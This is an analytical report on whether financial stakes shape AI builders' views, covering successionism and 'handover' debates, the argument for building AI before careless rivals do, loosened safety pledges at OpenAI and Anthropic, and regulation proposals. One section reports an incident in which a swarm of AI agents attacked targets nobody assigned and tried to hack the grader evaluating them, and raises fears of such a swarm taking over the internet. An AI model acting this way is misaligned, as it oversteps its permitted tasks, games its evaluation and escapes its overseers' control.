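No survey appears to have measured how many builders are successionists. The 30–40% figure in circulation is Teslo's estimate of how much of the AI safety community supports a "handover" to AI, according to Williams (2026) in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*. It concerns a different idea and a different group. A useful survey would ask builders separately whether they think succession is inevitable, permissible and good, because a single question would count Ball's industry colleagues and Faggella's audience together.

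Money cannot explain where the idea came from, because Moravec published his book decades before anyone could buy shares in a company like Anthropic. His identity as a roboticist may have influenced him, but people who find the thought of superior machines thrilling are also more likely to become roboticists. Sutton spent most of his career as an academic and later also worked for Google DeepMind. His remark about children doesn't show whether he held the view before he took the job.

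Others had more obvious stakes. Page was running one of the world's largest technology companies when he quarrelled with Musk. Verdon's company aims to build extremely efficient computers, so it benefits from a movement that calls for more computing as fast as possible. Its investors include Garry Tan, head of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, who put "e/acc" in his social media profile. Faggella has built a public reputation on the idea of a worthy successor. Critics can have a stake too, as Torres's reputation rests partly on warning about people like Faggella.

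Musk's statements are the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. In 2014 he wrote that he hoped humans were not just the bootloader for digital superintelligence. In October 2026, after founding xAI, he used the same image to describe a success. His stake in xAI could explain the change in tone. But twelve years of rapid progress may also have convinced him that superintelligence was inevitable, and people often try to see the good in what they can't prevent.

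Successionism would be bad marketing for most AI companies, because customers, voters and regulators are all human. If self-interest shaped what builders say and believe, executives would reject the view in public to protect their financial stake, and some employees would hold it privately to keep a clear conscience. Samuel and others have reported denials from chief executives and cheerful remarks from an unnamed researcher over drinks, which fits both predictions. But these reports fit equally well if nearly all builders sincerely reject successionism and a few don't. Most AI companies say they are trying to make their systems share human values, a goal that Samuel's successionists consider wrong.

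David Shapiro, who writes about AI, used to believe that humans were a stepping stone to machine life. He still finds the arguments for that view compelling and says there is no scientific reason humans must always be superior to machines, but he now rejects the idea that machines should replace us. His essay draws on the physicist Max Tegmark's description of machine life as able to redesign both its body and its mind. Tegmark campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, so a person can accept that machines could surpass us without wanting them to replace us.

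### Should people hand decisions to AI?

In November 2026, AI executives argued in public about "handover", an idea that people often confuse with successionism. In a handover, humanity survives and AI decides its future. *‘Handoverism’. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?* (Parekh, 2026) defines handoverism as the belief that humanity will, or should, give up control gently and by choice. Teslo discusses a version by the writer Scott Alexander, in which people become convinced that a godlike AI fully shares their values and then let it arrange the world as it sees fit. Someone could support this out of love for humanity. Teslo objects that it leaves little room for democracy, and that it's unclear how anyone could verify such an AI's benevolence.

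The argument became a dispute between companies on November 25, when *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Mills cited people familiar with internal discussions. She also listed past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had said that people would want to turn over "life-critical" decisions to AI, that democracies might need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries used them first, and that AI systems might one day lead research projects and give orders to human scientists. In a 2024 essay, he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources based on what they think is worth rewarding. An old company slide that emerged in a lawsuit described a "utopia ruled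 by god in a box".

Mills noted that Amodei had also said there would be many cases where humans should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Amodei had often argued publicly for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. Castro (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that Axios, which published the report, had blurred the difference between AI governing society and AI completing a task. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that he called AI governing society "a terrible idea". He had mixed views on AI completing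 tasks, and his examples were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software. Axios stood by its report.

His distinction covers most of the remarks on Mills's list, since a self-driving car makes life-critical decisions without governing anybody. It does not so easily cover AI systems that distribute a society's resources, which sounds a lot like government. Amodei had offered that as one possibility, though, and said that the AI's judgments could derive from human values. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks. Williams does not believe the denial, and argues that Amodei's writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders point towards handover.

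All the companies involved had something to gain. Mills (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Anthropic had listed on the stock market a week before the Axios report, and that its shares fell below their first-day price on the day of the report. Its rivals could present themselves as the companies that would keep people in charge. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected any "handover" of society, and Altman, like Amodei, called it a "terrible idea". Ball published his lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), on OpenAI's website a week before the Axios report, with a note that the views were his own. Some AI leaders told Mills privately that they feared talk of handing over decisions would feed a public backlash.

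Amodei openly accused some chief executives of self-interest. He said they were engaged in "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", repeating slogans about human control while building the same kinds of products as everyone else. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him about the slogans. His support is hard to interpret, because Microsoft competes with Anthropic but agreed in 2025 to invest in it.

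The executives' stated positions are too similar to show much about what each of them believes. All of their companies sell automation and benefit if the public feels that humans remain in control. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) suspects that most AI leaders have no better plan than a handover, even though they know people don't want one. The only alternative he considers at least as good is not building superintelligence, which none of them has proposed.

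Amodei did suggest limits that could hurt his company. He said it might make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI to give workers time to adapt, and to restrict how far AI may develop its successors without human supervision. Anthropic has said that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September 2026 and is speeding up work on the next model. A firm limit on Claude's role in that work would be much better evidence of Anthropic's commitment to human control than anything its chief executive posted in November.

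## Building AI because someone worse would: OpenAI and Anthropic

Companies that warn about AI while building it usually argue that powerful AI is coming anyway, so careful people should build it before careless ones do. The argument has three premises: somebody will build powerful AI whatever the speaker does, the speaker's company is more careful than the companies it might beat, and the company doesn't speed up the race much by joining it. The argument can be sound, and people can accept it without welcoming the end of humanity. But it is very convenient for people who already want to build AI, because it makes building it close to a duty.

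### The argument in numbers

Suppose a careless company is going to build a very powerful AI system, with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. A careful founder could start a second company, which would have a one-in-three chance of finishing first and, if it did, a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If she enters, the careless company still wins two-thirds of the time, which contributes 13.3 percentage points of risk, and her own company contributes 3.3. Entering lowers the total risk from 20% to 16.7%, so she should enter.

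But her entry might also speed up the race. She will hire researchers and raise money, and her rival may skip some tests to stay ahead of her. If this multiplies both companies' risks by 1.2, the total is back at 20%. With any larger multiplier, she has made the world more dangerous, even though she is twice as careful as her rival.

Let *R* be the risk if the rival wins, *r* the risk if the entrant wins, *p* the entrant's chance of winning, and *k* the factor by which entry raises both risks. Entry reduces the total risk only if *k* × [(1 − *p*)*R* + *pr*] is less than *R*. Small changes in these values can determine whether entry raises or lowers the total risk.

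| Assumption changed | Risk if she stays out | Risk if she enters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 16.7% |
| Entry raises every risk by a tenth | 20% | 18.3% |
| Her company's own risk is 16% | 20% | 18.7% |
| Her company's own risk is 16%, and entry raises every risk by a tenth | 20% | 20.5% |
| She has one chance in ten of winning | 20% | 19% |
| Without her, there is one chance in four that nobody builds it | 15% | 16.7% |

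A founder might put her company's risk at 10% when it is 16%, and assume that her entry won't speed up the race when it will, raising every risk by a tenth. Neither mistake alone would change whether she should enter, but together they make entering the wrong choice.

The founder's stake can bias her estimates of these numbers, because she can't look any of them up and nobody can rerun history without her company to see how fast the others would have gone. If she wants to enter, it suits her to think that AI is inevitable, that her team is unusually careful and that the race would have been just as fast without her. Errors in these beliefs would all favour entering, and an error of a few percentage points, about the size of the bias among the debaters, would be enough to change her conclusion. A campaigner who wants AI companies to close could make the opposite errors just as easily.

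The example leaves out some possible benefits of entry. A careful company might make safety discoveries that its rivals adopt, or persuade governments to act. The example also leaves out the moral objection that the founder would be exposing everyone else to a 10% risk without asking them. Someone who thinks this is wrong may reject the argument even if the calculation favors entry.

### "Someone other than Google"

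OpenAI's founders made the argument to one another before the company existed. On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the startup accelerator Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", according to Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. Altman did not say whether a new laboratory would speed up the race.

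Altman proposed that the technology belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit, but that the people working on it get "startup-like compensation". In emails from November 2015 that OpenAI later published, Musk objected that giving staff Y Combinator stock on top of a nonprofit salary "muddies the alignment of incentives". Under Altman's plan that month, the bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity, and researchers' contracts would refer to this rule.

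Musk's fear of Google seems to have been real. In 2016 he wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress", according to Tom's Hardware. When his lawsuit against OpenAI reached a jury in April 2026, he traced the company's whole history to his quarrel with Larry Page over speciesism, according to Fortune (2026). Musk accuses Altman of breaking a promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit that would benefit humanity, PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* (2026) reports.

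These private messages suggest that the founders weren't simply lying, but don't prove it. Altman was trying to recruit a rich man who was known to worry about Google, so his email was also a sales pitch. Each side in a lawsuit also publishes the documents that help it. The trial exhibits that The Verge (2026) lists are a better source than either side's selection. The wider evidence includes diary entries by Greg Brockman, another co-founder, who presumably wasn't writing for investors.

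Within two years the founders were applying the argument to each other. They had decided they needed a for-profit company to raise enough money, and Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, wanted to control it. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, writing for himself and Brockman, reminded Musk of his own fear that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, could use AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) to create a dictatorship. Sutskever said it would therefore be a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator. In the same email he asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

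Altman later testified that the co-founders felt no single person should control AGI (OPB, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, 2026). OpenAI's leaders say Musk instead tried to make the laboratory part of his car company, Tesla, which he called the only path that could hope to compete with Google. In an email quoted by Fortune (2024), he described even Tesla's chance of becoming a counterweight to Google as small but not zero. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. He may have sincerely believed that somebody had to balance Google's power, but that belief led him to conclude that a company he ran should do it.

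### When every company is the careful one

In 2021 a group of former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which has stated the argument more openly than anyone. It describes its decision to build a technology it considers dangerous as "a calculated bet": if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. A programmer who posts as kouteiheika quoted this passage on a forum and replied that the real danger was the rich and powerful keeping the technology to themselves. A company that is very careful about accidents could still create that danger.

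Musk founded xAI in 2023. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, cites his remark that as long as somebody is going to build AGI, he might as well try to be first. By then OpenAI, founded as the alternative to Google, had become one of the competitors that later alternatives had to catch. Critics have blamed OpenAI's rapid releases for starting an "arms race", according to Ethics Unwrapped, and Microsoft called the pace of its own chatbot release "frantic". This history casts some doubt on the premise that joining a race doesn't speed it up, though nobody knows how fast Google would have gone alone.

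Kevin Roose's book *The AGI Chronicles* shows that technology executives have been fighting over the dangers of AI for at least a decade, according to NPR's *Kevin Roose on the quasi-religious pursuit of artificial general intelligence* (2026). After reading the book, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior* (September 2026) that its major theme is the rivalry between Dario Amodei, Altman and Musk, each of whom believes that the others can't be trusted with extremely powerful AI.

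If each of the three founders thinks that he alone can be trusted, at most one of them is right. Each should therefore put his chance of being the exception at no more than one in three, unless something sets him apart besides his confidence, which the other two share. This argument applies only to the claim that nobody else can be trusted. Several companies can truthfully say that they are more careful than the worst one, and in the example that was enough to justify entering, as long as the race didn't speed up too much.

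OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help. This is consistent with the argument for building AI before someone worse does, because someone who wants a careful company to win, and doesn't mind which one, should help whichever is closest. But OpenAI's leaders would have to decide that a rival deserved their trust, and according to Cowen, each of these founders has decided that their rivals do not.

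Cowen thinks it is too cynical to say the founders just want money, since they already have plenty. When they say they are acting altruistically, he says, "you should actually believe them", even though they also have selfish reasons to do the same thing. He may well be right that they are sincere, but their estimates could still be wrong. And as long as a founder has both altruistic and ambitious reasons to build faster, he never has to find out which matter more to him.

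Cowen advises watching spending on computing power, which was still rising in September despite the talk of a pause. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the document Anthropic filed before selling shares, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the company's computing commitments at about $800 billion. Such spending shows that the talk of slowing down had done little to change what companies do. It doesn't reveal their motives, because greed, fear of rivals and a sincere wish to win on humanity's behalf would all lead a company to buy the same chips.

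### Promises the companies loosened or missed

A company's claim to be more careful than its rivals is easier to check when the company has made specific promises. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, to be used over four years. Less than a year later, both of the team's leaders had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team. People familiar with the team's work told *Fortune* in May 2024 that it had never received close to that share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

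One of the two leaders, Jan Leike, said on leaving that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", a complaint that Ethics Unwrapped also quotes. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. The promise had no yearly schedule, so OpenAI could have argued that it still had three years to keep it, but the team it had made the promise to no longer existed.

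Anthropic made its best-known promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy set out the safeguards required at each level of AI capability. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, under which falling behind on safety "requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that has no such unconditional commitment.

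Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. For instance, its models passed most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Second, governments had been slow to act, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security good enough to keep out the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

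Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the "someone worse would" argument as a further reason. If one developer paused while others went ahead, it says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An Anthropic executive told *TIME* more bluntly, in a remark that Semafor repeats, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

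Some of these reasons are better than others. A promise to do the impossible is useless, and the RAND finding supports Anthropic on that point. The tests' ambiguity is a weaker reason, because not knowing whether a model is dangerous normally calls for more caution, and Anthropic says it did apply the stricter safeguards in such cases. The worry about losing to careless rivals is reasonable, but Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", and it gave up the commitment because it expected to need the freedom later.

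The company kept some limits. It now has to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If the report relies heavily on the excuse that other companies' systems are just as dangerous, Anthropic's board and a separate oversight trust must approve it. The company also still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it clearly leads the race to a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The second is when strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, has strong safety measures and Anthropic's own are worse. According to the policy, however, the company will often lack the information to tell whether these situations apply. Anthropic issued three further revisions of the policy by the end of May.

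Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls Anthropic's safety work a "veneer" it used to market itself. She says the company always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm chatbots do now.

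### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which says Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses the company of courting investors, staff and the public with its safety branding even as it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for regulation that served its own interests. The statement acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but singles out Anthropic because the company presents itself as the safe one.

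The documents support much of this. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing, the company's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Anthropic announced the February change on its website with a detailed explanation, so "quietly" doesn't fit.

*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) describes an unusual mix of signatories, from safety researchers to people who want AI built as fast as possible. Max Tegmark signed, and so did Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc. By November 24 there were more than 1,000 signatories, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the newsletter of the group that organized the statement. People with such different stakes are unlikely to share the same selfish motive. They may not share the same objection either, since someone who wants no AI laws and someone who wants strict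 ones can both call a company's lobbying self-serving.

Some signatories would gain if Anthropic lost standing. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, now runs another AI company, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes AI models that anyone can download. Others lead organizations that campaign for a pause. The Center for AI Safety tied its announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), to the share sale, when it would attract the most attention and when investors most needed to hear any true criticism.

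Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, warned of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". The consistency test gives some support to this charge of motivated reasoning. But the statement doesn't compare the world with one in which Anthropic never existed. The careful company in the worked example is unsafe, with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, yet its entry reduces the total risk. Anthropic could likewise be unsafe, as the signatories say, and still be better than the alternative. To refute the company's argument, critics would have to show that it has made the race faster or its rivals more careless. Anthropic claims it has made its rivals more careful, pointing out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar safety policies within months of its first one, though they may have had other reasons to do so.

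### Does moral licensing explain the record?

Anthropic's reputation for caution may have made it easier for the company to become less cautious. Staff might have felt that years of safety work had earned them some latitude (moral credits), or that a decision by such a careful company couldn't be reckless (moral credentials). The February change looks like an effect of moral credentials because it was debatable, concerned the same subject as the company's good deeds, and took place in front of an audience that knew about them.

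But moral licensing is a poor first guess, because the experiments found little sign of it, except perhaps when others were watching. They also tested individuals soon after a small good deed, whereas a company with lawyers, investors and a board developed this policy over years. At least three other explanations predict that a company would loosen its promises.

| Explanation | When promises should loosen | Who should loosen most |
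|---|---|---|
| Moral licensing | Soon after good deeds that people noticed | Companies with the best safety records, even if competition is equal |
| Competition | When rivals catch up, with a return to strictness if they fall behind | Companies under most pressure from rivals |
| New information | After new findings, which should also tighten some promises | Companies whose findings changed most |
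| Opportunism | When keeping a promise is about to become expensive | Companies with the most expensive promises |

Competition best explains why both companies fell short of their promises. Anthropic gives it as a reason, and its share filing describes the same pressure. OpenAI, which doesn't have Anthropic's reputation for caution, also fell short. But a company's stated reason is weak evidence, because blaming rivals sounds better than most alternatives. New information explains why Anthropic abandoned fixed thresholds but not why it gave up the commitment to pause, because its tests had not shown that its models were safer than it had thought.

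The timing is consistent with opportunism. When Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause, its models were essentially chatbots and the promise was easy to keep. It changed the promise before reaching the levels at which keeping it might have become very burdensome. On the other hand, the company says it could have defined the future safeguards loosely enough to make compliance easy, and chose not to. Loose definitions would have preserved the promise on paper and avoided the bad publicity. Its earlier safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, in force since May 2025, also took real work, although Anthropic describes the burden as reasonable.

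Researchers could separate licensing from competition by comparing companies with similar models and rivals but different safety reputations. They would need to measure the share of promises each company kept, because a company that promises more has more to break. If people deciding to relax a rule wrote in internal messages about the good the company had already done, that would point to licensing, while estimates of a rival's release date would point to competition. Lawsuits sometimes make such messages public, as Musk's did.

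An AI company could also run an experiment on its own staff. A random half would describe the company's safety record and the other half would describe something neutral, then everyone would judge whether to release an imaginary model with worrying test results. Some would answer anonymously and others in front of colleagues. Detecting an effect of 0.15, as in the many-laboratory replication, would take about 1,400 people, roughly a quarter of Anthropic's workforce.

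Anthropic still promises to delay if it is clearly ahead, which offers another way to test whether competition led it to loosen its policy. If so, it should slow down once it has a clear lead. An opportunistic company would instead decide that its lead was smaller than it had seemed. Because the promise depends on whether Anthropic believes it is ahead, outsiders could tell the difference only if its staff had recorded their estimates of the lead, and what they would count as a clear one, before they knew what they would lose by delaying.

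## Warnings and reassurances about AI risk from people who profit from AI

A company that says it can't slow down alone, because careless rivals would overtake it, can ask the government to slow everybody down. Dario Amodei of Anthropic did this in September 2026, while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Some critics called his warning an advertisement, and others called it a bid to write the rules for his own industry. Other AI builders and investors, who also had a lot of money at stake, were saying there was little to fear.

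Anyone can warn or reassure in general terms without giving up much. Each detail of a proposed law puts a burden on somebody, so people's positions on those details are a better place to look for the influence of a financial stake.

### From the September call to the charge of capture

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development. He wrote that progress had sped up sharply since about that summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He was also worried about an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the "grader" evaluating their performance. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

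Amodei proposed three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with help from governments because the law makes some of this cooperation difficult. Democratic governments would also try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei did not ask anyone to stop training models. He wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

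Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. In a newsletter about the piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he added that Amodei was very concerned, but not enough to delay the share offering. A delay would not have slowed AI directly, but a company in the race can spend the money it raises on more computing power.

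On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson as saying the bill set out proposals Anthropic had advocated since June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published that June, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

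Under the draft, the US Commerce Department could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The department would also have to persuade a federal court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the court would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to its developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which campaigns for AI safety laws, said the bill made him "viscerally angry" and noted that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

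Under Anthropic's draft, independent evaluators would examine the companies and their models. But the evaluators could certify themselves, and the companies could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the results. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, which studies AI law, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". The draft would also override state laws on the most advanced models, including California's. Hashim compared it with the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July, which would override much the same laws but would set standards for evaluators and license them. He thought Anthropic's draft was better on companies' security and on the risks of automating AI research.

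Anthropic's leaked draft AI bill put the company "on the defensive" (Gold, 2026, *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*), and within days it promised to revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes a reply by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said that the damage thresholds came directly from California law, that the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse, and that the company would make clearer which powers the states should keep. He added that Amodei's ideas about pacing were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn them into law.

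Amodei (2026) outlined a stricter law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, the month Anthropic's shares began trading. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside each company. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause. He said Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, but conceded that being ahead "accelerates the field". That concession weakens the case for building AI before someone worse does.

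David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December in *AI leaders beg*.

### What the cynical explanations predict

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) rejects three cynical explanations for AI companies' warnings about AI risk. The explanations are that the companies are advertising how powerful their products are, distracting people from the harm AI does now, or trying to get their competitors banned. Each explanation predicts something about the rules a company would ask for.

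A company that uses warnings as advertising would want people to talk about the danger but would not want rules that delay its sales, so it would favor pledges, summits and published reports. The November plan doesn't fit this pattern, since a waiting period would delay Anthropic's own products. Advertisers also don't usually volunteer that their own products have misbehaved, yet Amodei wrote in September that incidents similar to the Hugging Face one, though less severe, had happened at Anthropic. The October draft fits better, because the text Anthropic gave to members of Congress left out the expensive idea of slowing down, which appeared in an essay that bound nobody. Cimino's explanation is reasonable, because drafting takes time, but a company that only wanted attention would also have left the idea out.

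The timing of the share offering doesn't establish whether self-interest shaped Amodei's September essay. The essay came shortly before the offering, but also within weeks of an investigation into the Hugging Face incident. Investors may like talk of AI that builds better AI, but talk of slowing it down may put them off.

If the companies wanted to distract people from present harms, they would ask for rules that covered only catastrophes and try to remove state laws about ordinary harms. Anthropic's draft half fits this. Its power to block models covered only very large disasters, but it left state laws on child safety and whistleblowers alone. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, so child safety laws probably cost it less than they cost companies with more young users. Amodei also warned about cyberattacks and economic disruption, which someone trying to draw attention away from the present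 would be unlikely to raise.

The accusation that AI companies are trying to shut out competitors makes the most economic sense. Suppose a new rule costs every AI developer $20 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of it on compliance, while a startup with $40 million would spend half. A large company could therefore gain from a rule that raised its own costs. It would want every AI developer to need an expensive license, with no exemption for small firms.

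In The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), the conservative commentator Erick Erickson gives the Civil Aeronautics Board as a historical example. US airlines gained control of the board, he writes, and in 40 years it never approved a new major national airline. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks "capture" is the wrong word for what AI companies are doing, because big business originated these regulations and has no need to capture them. On the left, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks it foolish to say that AI needs no regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Experts who spoke to the Associated Press for PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) likewise thought the two companies were trying to win public favor and set the terms of their own safety rules.

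Anthropic's draft did little to shut anyone out. It didn't require licenses even for evaluators, and rules for frontier models mostly bind the few companies rich enough to build them. Coordination between companies is the part of Amodei's plan that comes closest to shutting others out. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), Zephyr Teachout objects that AI companies have asked for immunity from laws against collusion, a regulator of their own, and freedom from state laws. If competitors are allowed to agree on how fast to develop AI, they may also end up protecting one another's positions, and Anthropic was in the lead. Yet Altman and Musk, whose companies were behind, welcomed the idea too. They might have hoped to catch up during a slowdown, or agreed with Amodei about the danger.

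The draft better fits a different kind of self-interest, that of a company that expects regulation anyway and can offer lawmakers a mild version before they write a harsh one. Self-certified evaluators, a demanding test in court and the removal of state laws would all suit such a company without harming its competitors. Hashim thought the bill read as if Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns. He quoted Mowshowitz as saying the company was "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone.

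That fear had some basis. Hashim says a "capricious executive branch" had already targeted Anthropic, and Mowshowitz cites the company's model Claude Fable 5 as evidence that the government can in practice take a model down first and argue about it afterward. He calls the way the government did this "terrible" and would like a formal procedure, though a much faster one than Anthropic proposed. A person with no shares in Anthropic could also want a judge to check a government that might use safety powers to punish its enemies. But someone mainly worried about catastrophe would presumably have told the judge to consider the harm of acting too late.

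*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, uses 100 news articles to identify 27 mechanisms by which AI companies influence regulation. The list is a useful guide to what to look for, but news articles can't show how often these mechanisms succeed, because journalists write about the cases that look suspicious.

### Warnings that came before the companies

Alexander has a stake of his own, because he helped Kokotajlo's group write *AI 2027*. He offers three arguments against the cynical explanations: experts with no ties to AI companies are just as worried, the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". Researchers can check the first with surveys.

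Alexander gives a good example of an early warning. In October 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, he took part in a long debate about the strategy of a group worried about superintelligence. A 62-page record of the debate survives. By July 2017 he worked at OpenAI, and he told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he hoped AI companies could be made to cooperate on safety. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. According to a *New Yorker* article that Alexander quotes, Hedley gave executives a presentation on avoiding an arms race by building a coalition of AI laboratories. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, the company's president, kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

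This history refutes the crudest charge against Amodei, that he invented the danger to sell shares, because there were no shares to sell. He also asked for much the same thing in 2017 and in 2026, although his wealth changed enormously in between. The accident experiments suggest that a belief deserves more trust if the person formed it before acquiring a stake.

But Amodei's early beliefs are evidence against self-interest only for the views he already held then. In 2013 he presumably had no opinion on whether a federal judge should defer to the Commerce Department, or on who should pay the people who evaluate AI models. Anthropic wrote its positions on those questions once it had a business to protect. His view of slowing down AI development has also changed. In 2023 he thought it made little sense, and Anthropic was still trying to catch OpenAI. By the time he recommended it, Anthropic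 was ahead. The models had also become much more capable, which is the reason he gives, so either that or self-interest could explain the change.

Alexander makes a good case that the plots would be foolish. A company that tells customers its product might kill them invites boycotts, lawsuits and bans. Companies that want friendly rules can usually get them by quieter means, and both safety campaigners and an adviser to the president attacked Anthropic for its efforts. But executives sometimes pursue bad plans, so the foolishness of a plot doesn't prove that nobody is pursuing it. A warning can also hurt the industry while helping one company in it. Amodei writes that many people have joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice it was known for, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He describes this as a way to make rivals more responsible, and it may well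 work, but it also means that caution helps Anthropic recruit.

Motivated reasoning requires no plan, so Alexander's argument against a conspiracy doesn't rule it out. A chief executive could sincerely fear AI and support regulation, yet still find himself preferring the rule that was easier on his company whenever two versions seemed equally defensible.

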